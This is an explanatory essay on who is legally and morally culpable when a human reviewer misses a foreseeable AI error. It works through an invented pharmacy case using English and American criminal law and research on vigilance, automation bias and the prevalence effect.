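# Who is culpable when a human overseer fails to catch a foreseeable AI failure

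## What is being asked, and what do culpability and foreseeability mean?

Human oversight of AI means giving a person, the overseer, the job of watching an automated system and correcting or stopping it when it goes wrong. Hospitals, banks, carmakers and government offices rely on it, and some AI laws now require it. Overseers sometimes miss a failure they were meant to catch. If the organisation could have expected the miss from the way it set up the job, it is no longer obvious who deserves the blame. Criminal courts, civil courts, regulators and moral philosophers have all dealt with this problem, and their answers sometimes differ.

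In an invented case, an online pharmacy uses an AI system to decide on repeat prescriptions, and a reviewer must approve each decision before the drugs go out. The reviewer gets through 900 in an eight-hour shift, one every 32 seconds. Nearly all of them are fine. In trials before the launch, the pharmacy's managers saw the system overlook a patient's blood thinner several times, always when a doctor's receptionist had typed the drug into the free-text notes instead of the medication list. They launched anyway because they expected the reviewer to catch such cases. Nobody told the reviewer about the pattern, and the managers chose a screen that puts the notes behind a separate tab. Late one afternoon the system passes a painkiller that is dangerous alongside blood thinners. The reviewer approves it, and the patient has a bleed on the brain and survives with lasting damage.

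Four parties could be to blame: the reviewer, the managers who designed the job, the pharmacy as a company (the deployer) and the software firm that built the system (the developer). The system itself is not one of them. AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them, according to *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the law-reform body for England and Wales. Being culpable means deserving blame for a wrong. People can cause harm, and companies often have to pay for it, without being culpable.

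### Four senses of "responsible"

All four parties are "responsible" for the injury in some sense, and arguments go wrong when people switch from one sense to another. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes causal, role, liability and moral responsibility, adapting a scheme by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the widest kind. A party has it if their contribution was a necessary element in some set of conditions that together sufficed for the harm. That includes the reviewer's click, the developer's design choices and the managers' choice of screen. It also includes the entry typed by the receptionist who put the blood thinner in the notes, whom hardly anyone would blame. People hear "cause" as "blame" so readily that NHS England has advised staff who investigate patient-safety incidents to avoid the word. Porter and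 colleagues disagree, arguing that investigators who cannot talk about causes cannot work out how the harm came about.

Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, meaning what a person must bring about or prevent in the future. The reviewer on the night shift has the same role as the one who approved the painkiller, but has no causal connection to the injury. Porter and colleagues think it is fair to impose a role only if its duties are clear, answer a real need, are feasible and do not clash with the person's other duties. The reviewer's role may not meet the last two conditions, because a quota of one decision every 32 seconds competes with any instruction to check for interactions. Porter and colleagues also object to a UNESCO recommendation under which responsibility for AI-based decisions should "always" follow a person's role. They think a role is necessary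 but not sufficient for liability or blame, since a system can cause harm even when no role-holder has done anything wrong.

Liability is exposure to a legal sanction, whether punishment or an order to pay compensation. A party can be liable without being at fault. If the reviewer was careless at work, for example, the pharmacy may have to compensate the patient even if no manager did anything wrong, because vicarious liability makes employers legally responsible for their employees' civil wrongs.

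Moral responsibility has two layers in this scheme. An outcome can be attributed to a party, and the party owes others an explanation for it, if the party caused it, had control over its own actions and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. The party is to blame only if it also fell short of a duty, or of a standard of care that others could fairly expect. The managers chose the quota freely and had seen the trial results, so their control and knowledge are easy to establish. The reviewer could have opened the tab but had no particular reason to think it mattered for that prescription, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the reviewer knew enough. Philosophers also dispute whether the pharmacy, as distinct from the people in it, can deserve blame. Porter and colleagues accept that it can, but only in the sense that a company's moral responsibility reduces to that of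 its members.

Their own example separates the senses further. A remote operator sees that a crewless cargo ship is about to hit another vessel, but loses the connection before sending a command. The ship switches to autonomous mode, salt on its cameras disables the collision-avoidance system, and several of the other vessel's crew die. The missing command is one of the causes of the collision, and the operator had a legal duty to act. But the operator could not send the command, and so is not morally responsible for the deaths unless there was some other alarm to raise. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system in such circumstances.

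### The ladder of fault

For most crimes, a prosecutor must prove both a wrongful act or omission and a guilty state of mind, known as mens rea. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) explains that requiring a guilty state of mind limits punishment to people who deserve it and helps determine how much they deserve. In the United States Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021), Justice Kagan listed four such states "in descending order of culpability". The usual American definitions come from the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that courts consult even where no legislature has enacted it. The table shows the Congressional Research Service's example, a glass on a restaurant rooftop, alongside the pharmacy example.

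| State of mind | Meaning | On the rooftop | At the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person wants the result | A patron throws the glass at somebody below | Someone approves the painkiller in order to injure the patient |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain of the result | A patron drops the glass on a crowd, sure that it will hit someone but without that aim | A manager launches the system, practically certain that it will injure a patient |
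| Recklessness | The person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and takes it | A patron leaves the glass on the ledge, aware that it may fall on someone | A manager sees that the reviewer may well miss dangerous errors, and keeps the quota |
| Negligence | The person is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it | A patron leaves the glass on the ledge without a thought | A reviewer never realises that skipping the notes endangers patients |

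Most arguments about oversight concern the two lowest levels of culpability, recklessness and negligence. Both require a gross departure from the conduct of a law-abiding or reasonable person, but only recklessness requires awareness of the risk. A person can be reckless without thinking harm is likely. Someone who speeds through a crowded area, for example, may be reckless even if the chance of hitting anyone is far less than even. Job titles do not determine which level applies. A reviewer who knows the danger but has stopped reading has moved towards recklessness, while a manager who never opened the trial report may have been only negligent.

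That difference can decide whether there is a crime. Under the Model Penal Code, if an offence doesn't specify a state of mind, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness, so inattention alone is criminal only if the offence specifies negligence. For strict-liability offences, which often concern dangerous goods such as explosives, the defendant's state of mind is irrelevant. Most continental European systems have two categories, intent and negligence, and their lawyers disagree about which one covers conscious risk-taking. In English law, a negligent killing is manslaughter only if the negligence is gross, but a driver who causes a death by merely careless driving commits a separate offence.

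### Failing to act

Overseers usually fail by not acting, and criminal law restricts punishment for inaction. The Model Penal Code allows liability for an omission only if the person was physically capable of acting, and only where the offence expressly covers omissions or the law otherwise imposes a duty to act. Hawaii enacted the duty rule, and the official commentary on the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Penal liability based on an omission* (1972) calls liability for pure inaction "fraught with dangers" without such a limit. England has a similar rule, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, the guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, under which a failure to act cannot amount to that crime unless a duty of care already existed.

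A visitor to the pharmacy's office who noticed the dangerous prescription on the screen and kept quiet would therefore normally commit no crime. The reviewer is different, because a job can create a legal duty to act. According to the textbook *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022), duties under contract and tort law (the law of civil wrongs) count under the Model Penal Code. In *Rex v Pittwood*, an English case of 1902, Pittwood kept the gate at a railway crossing and failed to close it, and a train struck a hay cart and killed a man. The court held Pittwood guilty of manslaughter because the gatekeeper's duty was to protect the public from oncoming trains.

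Managers can have duties of their own. Under English law, anyone who has helped to create a situation and knows, or ought to know, that it has become life-threatening must normally take reasonable steps to save the person in danger. If the pharmacy's patient had died, a prosecutor could have asked whether the trial results put the managers under that duty.

### Three questions inside "foreseeable"

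Someone who calls the pharmacy accident foreseeable may mean that the AI's error was to be expected, or that the reviewer's failure to catch it was. In either case, we still need to ask who was in a position to expect it.

Civil law sets a low bar for finding an AI's error foreseeable. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that has passed an enormous number of safety tests and then injures an infant, for reasons nobody can establish. Under English negligence law that injury can still be reasonably foreseeable, because even very small risks count and nobody needs to have predicted the exact mechanism. The Law Commission acknowledges that this reasoning, taken far enough, could make every harm from an unpredictable system foreseeable. But foreseeability alone does not establish liability, because a manufacturer that took all reasonable precautions has not breached its duty. Gross negligence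 manslaughter has a much stricter test, under which a reasonable person in the defendant's role must have been able to foresee a serious and obvious risk of death. The court considers what was known at the time of the breach, not what a proper check would have revealed. The pharmacy's managers had seen the blood-thinner error happen, so they knew of a specific failure and not just that software sometimes fails.

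Whether anyone could expect the reviewer to miss the error depends more on the job than on the software. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, trace failures of oversight to five sources: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. At the pharmacy, the quota is part of the workflow and the tab is part of the interface. Tiredness is a human factor, though it also depends on the shift length, which managers set. Chiodo and colleagues suspect that overseers who can only accept or halt a decision are especially prone to fatigue and to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation over other evidence. They based their list on ethics consultations with start-ups, then compared it with published research. The list can guide a search for faults, but estimating how often each occurs requires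 experiments on how people monitor machines.

Different people often know different facts needed to foresee a failure. The developer may know that its model handles free text badly but not how many decisions the pharmacy wants per shift. The reviewer can feel their attention slipping at four o'clock but has never seen the trial results. In this version, the managers knew about both the model's weakness and the workload.

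Small changes to the facts can change who could have foreseen what. If only the developer had seen the blood-thinner error, in its own tests, and had kept quiet, it could have expected the error, while the managers could have expected only that a hurried reviewer would miss things. If the reviewer instead had five minutes for each prescription and a written warning about the notes, but was watching football, the managers could still have expected the error but would have had much less reason to expect the miss. In a third version, the pharmacy's engineers know about the notes and its personnel staff know about the pace, but the two groups never talk, so no one person knows both. This is a problem for a prosecutor, because a company generally commits a crime of knowledge or recklessness only if the law can attribute a particular person's state of mind to it.

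Asking who knew also gives managers a perverse incentive not to test the system, because not knowing about a risk makes them harder to hold culpable, at least where the offence requires awareness of it.

### Why the precedents come from transport and medicine

Courts have seldom ruled on anything like the pharmacy case. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges, takes the view that English private law has never before had to address autonomy in anything but humans, according to *AI and liability*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's account of the taskforce's consultation. The nearest precedents come from settings where people have long supervised dangerous machines and procedures, and where a lapse can kill. The Crown Prosecution Service lists medical care, workplaces (including ships, airports and aeroplanes) and custody as the most frequent settings for gross negligence manslaughter.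 Legal duties in these settings are often well settled, so a court need not debate, for example, whether a doctor owes a patient a duty of care. Designers of newer automation in cars and hospitals also commonly rely on a person to step in, and Porter and colleagues note that researchers have already documented the worry that this person will take all the blame.

These precedents apply only partly to AI. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that the familiar models of oversight assume identifiable moments at which a human can intervene. There may be no such moments when an AI agent plans and carries out a long chain of small actions on its own. Checking every action defeats the purpose of delegating, and checking the overall pattern can come too late to prevent the harm. Baum and colleagues would add a stage of oversight before the agent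 starts, when a person sets rules for what it may do and when it must stop and ask. A court that looked only for the moment when somebody should have intervened could miss a fault at that earlier stage. The pharmacy's reviewer, however, sees one decision at a time and can refuse it, so their position is much closer to Pittwood's at the crossing gate.

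## Can an overseer's lapse be predicted before it happens?

Managers can estimate how often the pharmacy's reviewer will get a prescription wrong, but nobody can tell in advance which one it will be. Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured how well people watch for rare problems, and they have found several reasons why trained and willing people miss them. Attention declines during a long watch. People check a system less when it usually works (automation complacency), and they tend to accept its recommendations (automation bias). They also overlook things that seldom turn up. The original experiments used dials, flight simulators and images of baggage, so their results apply only loosely to checking an AI system's output.

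### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft searched for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They had extensive training and every reason to do well, but the longer they watched, the more signals they missed. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised the Clock Test. According to Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, participants watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white surface in one-second steps. About once every two minutes the pointer skipped a step, and they had to report the skip.

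*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a 1993 report from the US National Research Council, describes early vigilance tests in which observers' accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later experiments confirmed the decline, though its size varies. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, includes results from three laboratories. Within two hours, detection fell from roughly 85% to 75% in one laboratory and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two. At least half of the loss usually comes in the first 15 minutes, so tiredness at the end of a shift cannot fully explain it.

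A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes restored Mackworth's participants completely. Appeals to try harder are less promising. Shalev reports that performance rose sharply when participants received a telephone message urging more effort, but the 2025 review attributes the improvement to the interruption and concludes that urging people to pay attention had no effect. Telling participants to be on high alert at a particular time did not help either. A manager who schedules breaks for reviewers has therefore done more to prevent lapses than one who sends them a memo about concentration.

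People also detect fewer important events, and their attention declines more steeply, when harmless events arrive faster. This happens even if the proportion of important events stays the same.

Researchers still disagree about why detection declines. Observers may become worse at telling signals from non-signals, or more reluctant to report doubtful cases. Experiments in the 1960s supported both explanations. The 2025 review raises a third possibility, that people stop looking for a while, which could easily be mistaken for a mixture of the other two. The dispute matters for blame because letting a doubtful case through is closer to a choice than failing to see it. An organisation can also make its overseers more reluctant to report, for instance by criticising them for false alarms.

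Mackworth's results apply most directly to people who watch a continuous process, such as safety drivers, because the skips his subjects watched for lasted only a moment. A prescription stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin sees the same decline in vigilance in the distracted operator of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

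### Trusting a system that usually works

Many overseers have other work to do while they monitor. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues gave 24 adults three simultaneous tasks on a simple flight simulator. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while a computer watched four gauges and corrected faults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. The computer caught 14 of them (87.5%) in every block for a quarter of the participants and nine (56.25%) for another quarter. For the other half, it alternated between these two rates from block to block. The researchers told everyone that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

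After 40 minutes, participants whose computer alternated between good and poor performance were detecting more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those whose computer performed constantly did much worse, with no significant difference between the good computer and the poor one. Constant performance seems to have made people complacent even when it was poor. For the last 20 minutes, the computer detected no faults. The participants who were used to constant performance improved, but they still detected fewer faults than the others.

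Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993) gives a fuller account, covering two experiments with 40 participants. Encouragingly for oversight, people caught failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, however reliable the automation was. In these experiments, they became complacent when they had to divide their attention between a system that seemed to be working and other tasks that clearly needed manual control.

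The simulator's automation failed several times every ten minutes, whereas a modern AI system may run for days without a serious error. Parasuraman and colleagues expected complacency to be a danger at 99% reliability too, but did not test this. Accidents such as the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 suggest they were right to worry. Before the crash, the autothrottle malfunctioned and, according to Htin, the pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes because the system had been so reliable. Htin calls this a decline in vigilance, but complacency fits better, since the pilots were relying on a device with a good record, not searching a display for hours.

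Automation bias leads to errors of omission, where someone overlooks a problem because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, where someone follows the system's bad advice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found automation bias in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams. They concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Htin describes a 2016 case in which people in a simulated fire followed a robot guide that had already malfunctioned, despite a clearly marked safe route. But people fleeing a fire have little time to think, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a reviewer does at a desk.

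Evidence from newer AI systems supports the same conclusion. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, cite studies from 2021 to 2025 in which users often accepted incorrect AI recommendations, and in which the system's explanations did not reliably solve the problem. They argue that every satisfactory use makes people rely on a system a little more, while severe failures are too rare to correct the habit. The paper is a perspective piece that presents no new data and does not estimate how common the problem is. Still, its argument applies to the pharmacy's reviewer, who has seen thousands of sound decisions for every dangerous one.

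### Errors that seldom turn up

Rare failures would be harder to catch even for a reviewer with perfect concentration and no trust in the machine. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search artificial baggage X-rays for targets. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, 16% when one bag in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

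Very rare targets can be even harder to spot. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players of a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Game players have little at stake, so the 27% figure does not predict how often professionals would spot such items.

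Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session, where half the cases had cancer. Expert readers missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in the separate session. The images were the same, so harder cases can't explain the difference.

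*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several obvious remedies that have failed. Researchers have made people wait before answering, split the display in two and used eye trackers to show searchers which areas they had not looked at. None of these removed the effect. Filming people improved their detection overall but did not narrow the gap between rare and common targets. Results for having two people search are mixed.

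Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, are more optimistic. They argue that people who almost never see a target get into the habit of answering quickly, and they found that letting participants correct their last response easily reduced misses. Some misses are apparently accidental responses that people notice a moment too late. An "undo" button is easy to add, so it makes sense to give reviewers one, but it won't help a reviewer who never noticed the blood thinner.

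### When people do catch errors

In several of these experiments, people monitored well when watching was their only task, when they had just had a break, or when the system's performance varied enough to keep them alert, which suggests that an oversight role needs conditions like these. Chiodo and colleagues take four more general conditions from earlier research: the overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene effectively, and share the aims of the oversight. The pharmacy's reviewer can refuse a prescription and presumably wants patients to be safe, but lacks an understanding of how the system fails and enough time to apply it.

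Some of these conditions depend on the organisation more than on the overseer. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) include the time available, the division of responsibilities and interface design among the factors that determine whether oversight works. They also point out that detecting errors depends on how detectable they are, which is easy to forget when choosing a reviewer. In an extreme example from Htin, a hospital buys an AI tool because it finds patterns in scans that no human eye can see, then asks a doctor to verify its findings by eye, which is impossible.

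Gaube and colleagues say that some oversight may not be humanly possible, citing Ben Green's 2022 review of human oversight policies. They add that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Kasneci and Kasneci also warn of reviewers who are present in name only because they lack time, evidence or authority. Gaube and colleagues still believe that good design can make oversight effective, though they concede that researchers don't yet understand when it does. They recommend several layers of oversight, so that one person checks individual outputs and another looks for patterns across weeks of them. At the pharmacy, that second person might have noticed that the dangerous errors all involved the free-text notes.

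Expertise helps to a limited extent. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people practised a detection task over several hundred trials until it became automatic, and their performance then stayed stable throughout the watch. But a prescription is more complicated than a laboratory display, so checking one may not become automatic. Htin proposes that deployers train overseers on the system's failures as well as its normal operation, as American railway rules require for train control. This is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that training does not prevent automation bias, provided that training can teach people what a particular error looks like without curing their general tendency to trust the machine.

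Testing people and giving them feedback has some of the best experimental support. Becker and colleagues asked students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T in only one display out of ten. They analyzed results from 102 participants after excluding nine for too many false alarms. Some participants also saw 50 test displays, with feedback after each answer. These displays contained a T every time for some of them and half of the time for others. The tests improved detection on the ordinary displays, and false alarms remained rare. In a second experiment, participants looked for both Ts and Os, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the test displays. A further experiment suggested that the tests worked mainly by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the improvement.

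Airports already do something similar by projecting fake weapons onto X-ray images of real luggage, mostly to train screeners and check their performance. The method is not always the best. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

The pharmacy could copy the airports by adding fake prescriptions to the queue. Becker and colleagues' second experiment implies that the fakes would have to resemble the real errors, so some should have a blood thinner buried in the notes. The managers, unlike the reviewer, knew enough to write such a test.

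### Estimating the misses in advance

A simple calculation shows how much an organisation can know beforehand. The figures are illustrative and do not come from any real workplace. A reviewer sees 300 items in an eight-hour day, which allows 96 seconds for each. Over 220 working days that makes 66,000 items. If 0.2% of them contain a harmful error, there are 132 errors in a year. A reviewer who catches 70% of them stops about 92, and about 40 get through:

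expected misses = items × error rate × (1 − catch rate) = 66,000 × 0.002 × 0.3 ≈ 40

The table varies the workload and the catch rate. Its last row uses the pace of the invented pharmacy, 900 items a day.

| Items per day | Seconds per item | Errors per year | Missed at a 90% catch rate | Missed at 70% | Missed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 192 | 66 | 7 | 20 | 33 |
| 300 | 96 | 132 | 13 | 40 | 66 |
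| 900 | 32 | 396 | 40 | 119 | 198 |

A faster reviewer meets more errors and probably catches a smaller share of them. If going from 300 items a day to 900 reduces the catch rate from 70% to 50%, misses rise fivefold, from 40 to 198 a year. If the organisation instead hires a second reviewer, gives each of them 150 items a day, and the catch rate rises to 90%, the same 66,000 items a year produce 13 misses instead of 40. One extra salary then prevents about 26 harmful errors a year. The organisation would have to test whether the catch rate would really rise that much.

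The number of misses is easier to predict for a year than for a week. If the misses are independent, the yearly total will fall between 27 and 52 in about 19 years out of 20, and a year without any is practically impossible. The expected number in a single week is 0.9, and about four weeks in ten will pass without a miss, so a manager who looks only at last week's record could easily conclude that the oversight is working perfectly.

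The catch rate is the hardest number to obtain, since nobody automatically learns about the errors that get through. Rechecking a sample of approved items is inefficient. In the 300-item example, only about one approved item in 1,700 is harmful, so rechecking 1,000 of them would probably find none or one. Planting errors is more informative. If a reviewer catches 35 out of 50, the true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 56% and 81%, which is imprecise but enough to rule out 99%. However, Becker and colleagues found that planting errors can itself improve detection, so an organisation that measures the rate this way and then stops planting errors may overestimate how well its reviewers do afterwards. Evans and colleagues avoided that problem by adding their cases very slowly.

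An average catch rate can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose that 30 of the 132 errors are in notes behind a separate tab, and the reviewer catches three of those and 89 of the other 102. The overall catch rate is still 70%, but 27 of the 40 missed errors are in the notes. Managers who know this can predict what kind of error the reviewer will miss as well as how many.

A second check also helps less when both reviewers have trouble with the same material. Two reviewers who each independently catch 70% of errors would let about 12 through. If both struggle equally with the notes, about 26 would get through, nearly all in the notes. Moving the notes to the main screen might do more good than hiring the second reviewer.

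### From the rate to the single miss

An organisation that expects forty misses a year can hardly claim surprise when one occurs, even though it cannot predict which prescription will injure someone. Whether anyone is at fault is a separate question. Forty misses might be far fewer than before the AI system arrived, or several times more. The organisation has to ask whether it could reasonably have prevented more of them, which depends on the alternatives and their cost.

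It is hard to judge a reviewer by their catch rate because very different conduct can produce the same rate. Two reviewers could each catch about 70% of the errors in 300 items. One reads every item carefully but fails to recognise three errors in ten. The other approves three items in ten without reading them and catches every error in the rest.

Deciding whether a reviewer is to blame for a particular miss requires evidence about how long the item was on the screen, whether the reviewer opened the notes, how many items had come before it that day, and whether colleagues catch the same error when they see it. *Errors in visual search* (Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, 2024) distinguishes random misses, where the same person might well catch the target on another look, from deterministic ones, which happen every time the target appears in a certain place in a certain scene. The paper suggests that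 this distinction may affect how a court sees an error. If many reviewers overlook a drug behind the tab, the screen is more likely to be the cause. If the others all find it, and the log shows that this reviewer approved the prescription after two seconds on a quiet morning, the fact that 40 misses a year were expected does little to excuse the reviewer.

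## When is the individual overseer legally at fault?

A prosecutor who charges an overseer has to prove that a particular miss was a crime, however many misses the organisation expected. In England and Wales, the usual charge against someone whose inattention at work kills a person is gross negligence manslaughter. The pharmacy's reviewer could have faced that charge only if the patient had died. The patient survived, and English law has no general crime of injuring people by carelessness.

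### What the prosecutor must prove

In 2017 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of an optometrist, Honey Rose, and set out what the prosecution has to prove. The Law Gazette report of the case lists five elements:

1. The defendant owed the victim a duty of care.
2. The defendant negligently breached that duty.
3. Anyone reasonable could have foreseen that the breach created a serious and obvious risk of death.
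4. The breach caused the death.
5. The breach was so exceptionally bad that it calls for punishment and not only compensation.

Courts decide the first two elements, duty and breach, under the ordinary civil law of negligence. The reviewer's job probably creates a duty to the patient, just as Pittwood's job created one to people using the crossing. Whether the reviewer breached it depends on what a competent person in the same job would have done, so evidence of whether other reviewers open the notes would matter to both sides.

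Only a risk of death satisfies the third element, as the Court of Appeal repeated in *Zaman, Regina v* (2017). If a competent reviewer would have foreseen nothing worse than a stomach ulcer, the prosecution fails even though the patient died.

Even an omission that looks very bad may not make an overseer liable for a death, because it may not have caused the death. In the Court of Appeal's *Misra & Anor, R v* (2004), two junior doctors, Amit Misra and Rajeev Srivastava, had failed to recognise a severe infection after a routine knee operation, and their patient died. A ward sister said that she had suggested blood cultures and that Misra had disagreed. The results would have taken 48 hours, too long to save the patient, so the prosecution could use the missing cultures only as a sign of inattention. Similarly, if a pharmacist would have handed over the painkiller whatever the reviewer clicked,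 the click did not cause the death.

The fifth element is the hardest to prove. The trial judge in Misra told the jury that mistakes, even very serious ones, were "nowhere near enough", and that the conduct had to be "truly exceptionally bad". The jury still convicted both doctors, after hearing one expert testify that he would have considered failing a third- or fourth-year medical student who missed the same signs.

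None of the five elements requires the defendant to have noticed the danger. The case that settled this involved a man watching a machine.

### A disconnected tube

John Asare Adomako was the anaesthetist for the latter part of an eye operation in Croydon in January 1987. The tube carrying oxygen to the patient came loose from the ventilator, and Adomako failed to notice for six minutes, according to Hachette Learning's *R v Adomako (1994)*. The patient's heart stopped, and attempts to resuscitate the patient failed. A jury convicted Adomako of manslaughter, and he received a six-month suspended sentence.

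The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld the conviction in *Regina v Shulman, Regina v Prentice, Regina v Adomako; Regina v Holloway* (1994). Lord Mackay held that prosecutors need not prove recklessness. Jurors must decide whether the defendant's conduct was bad enough to be criminal, given the risk of death and "all the circumstances in which the defendant was placed". He admitted that this test was somewhat circular, since it defines a crime as conduct that a jury thinks criminal, but he thought a closer definition would give only "a spurious precision". Misra's lawyers later argued that the offence was so vague that it breached human rights law, but the Court of Appeal disagreed.

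Adomako's job, like many oversight roles, was to watch for a deadly failure in equipment that nearly always works. But the signs of the disconnection were obvious and continued for minutes, and he had only one patient to watch. A reviewer with 32 seconds for each prescription has much less opportunity to notice and correct a mistake.

### The American equivalent

The nearest offence in the Model Penal Code is negligent homicide, which uses the definition of negligence in section 2.02(2)(d). The table compares the two offences.

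| | English gross negligence manslaughter | Negligent homicide under the Model Penal Code |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Serious and obvious risk of death | Substantial and unjustifiable risk of death |
| Point of view | A reasonable person with the knowledge available at the time of the breach | A reasonable person in the defendant's situation, given the circumstances the defendant knew about |
| Degree of fault | Truly exceptionally bad, and criminal in the jury's judgement | A gross deviation from reasonable care |
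| Defendant who was aware of the risk | Can be guilty of the same offence | Can be guilty of manslaughter, a more serious offence, if reckless |
| Maximum sentence | Life imprisonment | Five years |

An American defendant can argue that the risk was justified, because the American test requires it to be "unjustifiable." A reviewer who works fast so that thousands of patients get their drugs on time has a good reason for taking a risk, and a jury should consider it. Justification is not a separate issue among the five English elements, but English jurors can still consider the reviewer's reason as one of the circumstances.

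The code, like English law, generally doesn't make negligent injury a crime, but it makes an exception for injuries caused with a deadly weapon. It also punishes people who recklessly put someone in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody gets hurt. A reviewer who knowingly takes such a risk could therefore commit a crime before anything goes wrong. States have adopted the code to different degrees. Tennessee uses a similar definition of negligence, and a jury there convicted the nurse RaDonda Vaught of criminally negligent homicide in 2022.

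### The images in the Rose case

On 15 February 2012, the optometrist Honey Rose tested the eyes of seven-year-old Vincent Barker at Boots Opticians in Ipswich. An assistant had already photographed the backs of his eyes. According to the Court of Appeal's *Honey Maria Rose v R* (2017), the images showed a swollen optic nerve, and an expert said that any competent optometrist would have sent the boy to hospital urgently. Rose recorded no concerns. Five months later, Vincent died of hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain that surgeons could have treated until the day he died.

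The shop's software kept no record of when anyone opened an image. Rose seems to have looked at different images by mistake, perhaps another patient's, according to the At Work Partnership's *Legal News*.

Optometrists have a statutory duty to examine the inside of the eye, and Rose accepted on appeal that she had this duty. The trial judge told the jury to consider what a competent optometrist would have recognised, knowing what Rose would have known if she had done the examination properly. The jury convicted her, and the judge gave her a two-year suspended sentence.

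The Court of Appeal held that the judge had misdirected the jury. *Rose v Regina* (2017) quotes a judgment that describes foreseeability as "objective and prospective". This means the court considers what a reasonable person, rather than Rose, would have foreseen at the moment of the breach. At that moment, a reasonable optometrist who had not examined Vincent's eyes would have known only that a serious disease might go undetected. That was not enough, because the risk of death must be obvious without further investigation. The court added that the result might have been different if Vincent had arrived with symptoms that would have alerted a competent optometrist. His record card mentioned a few headaches over Christmas but noted that they had gone.

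The ruling oddly favours an optometrist who does less of the job. If an optometrist opens Vincent's photographs, sees the swelling and carelessly dismisses it as a camera fault, a jury may convict, because the optometrist had evidence that any competent colleague would recognise as an emergency. An optometrist who never opens the photographs has no such evidence, so the case fails on foreseeability and no jury considers how bad the conduct was. *Gross Negligence (Medical) Manslaughter and the Puzzling Implications of Negligent Ignorance* (Mullock, 2018) examines the ruling and what it means for the medical profession.

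According to the passage quoted by Stern (2017), Rose's own barrister, the judges accepted this because ruling otherwise would make professionals guilty of manslaughter whenever they skipped a routine eye or blood test that would have revealed a fatal condition. That overstates the danger, because the prosecution would still have to prove that skipping the test was exceptionally bad. But a strict rule on foreseeability lets a judge stop a weak case early, before jurors who know that a child died have to decide what the defendant should have expected.

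The Court of Appeal called Rose's breach serious and left it to her regulator, which removed her from the register in 2022 (OT, *Optometrist Honey Rose erased from GOC register*, 2022).

Failing to look does not always help a defendant. Misra and Srivastava never saw their patient's blood results, which were on the hospital computer from 9.47 on the Saturday evening. Misra said the laboratory normally flagged abnormal results, so he assumed these were normal. Srivastava had no password for the computer and relied on the nurses to tell him. Both were much like an overseer who trusts a system because no alarm has sounded. Their reliance did not excuse either doctor, because the patient's fever, racing pulse and low blood pressure were already on his charts. Those signs made the danger obvious without the blood results, whereas Vincent appeared well.

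### Would Rose protect someone who reviews an AI system?

The barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2017) points out that the law of gross negligence manslaughter is the same in medicine as in other workplaces. The ruling in Rose should therefore apply to an office where people check an AI system's decisions, although the judges did not have such offices in mind. The pharmacy's reviewer is in a similar position to Rose, with the notes behind the tab in place of the photographs. Until the reviewer opens the notes, nothing suggests that this patient takes a blood thinner.

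The reviewer's job exists only because the AI system makes mistakes, as a prosecutor might point out, but that does not distinguish the reviewer from Rose. Both sides in Rose agreed that optometrists examine the inside of the eye to find disease, including disease that can kill. The court still held that the mere possibility of finding something was not enough.

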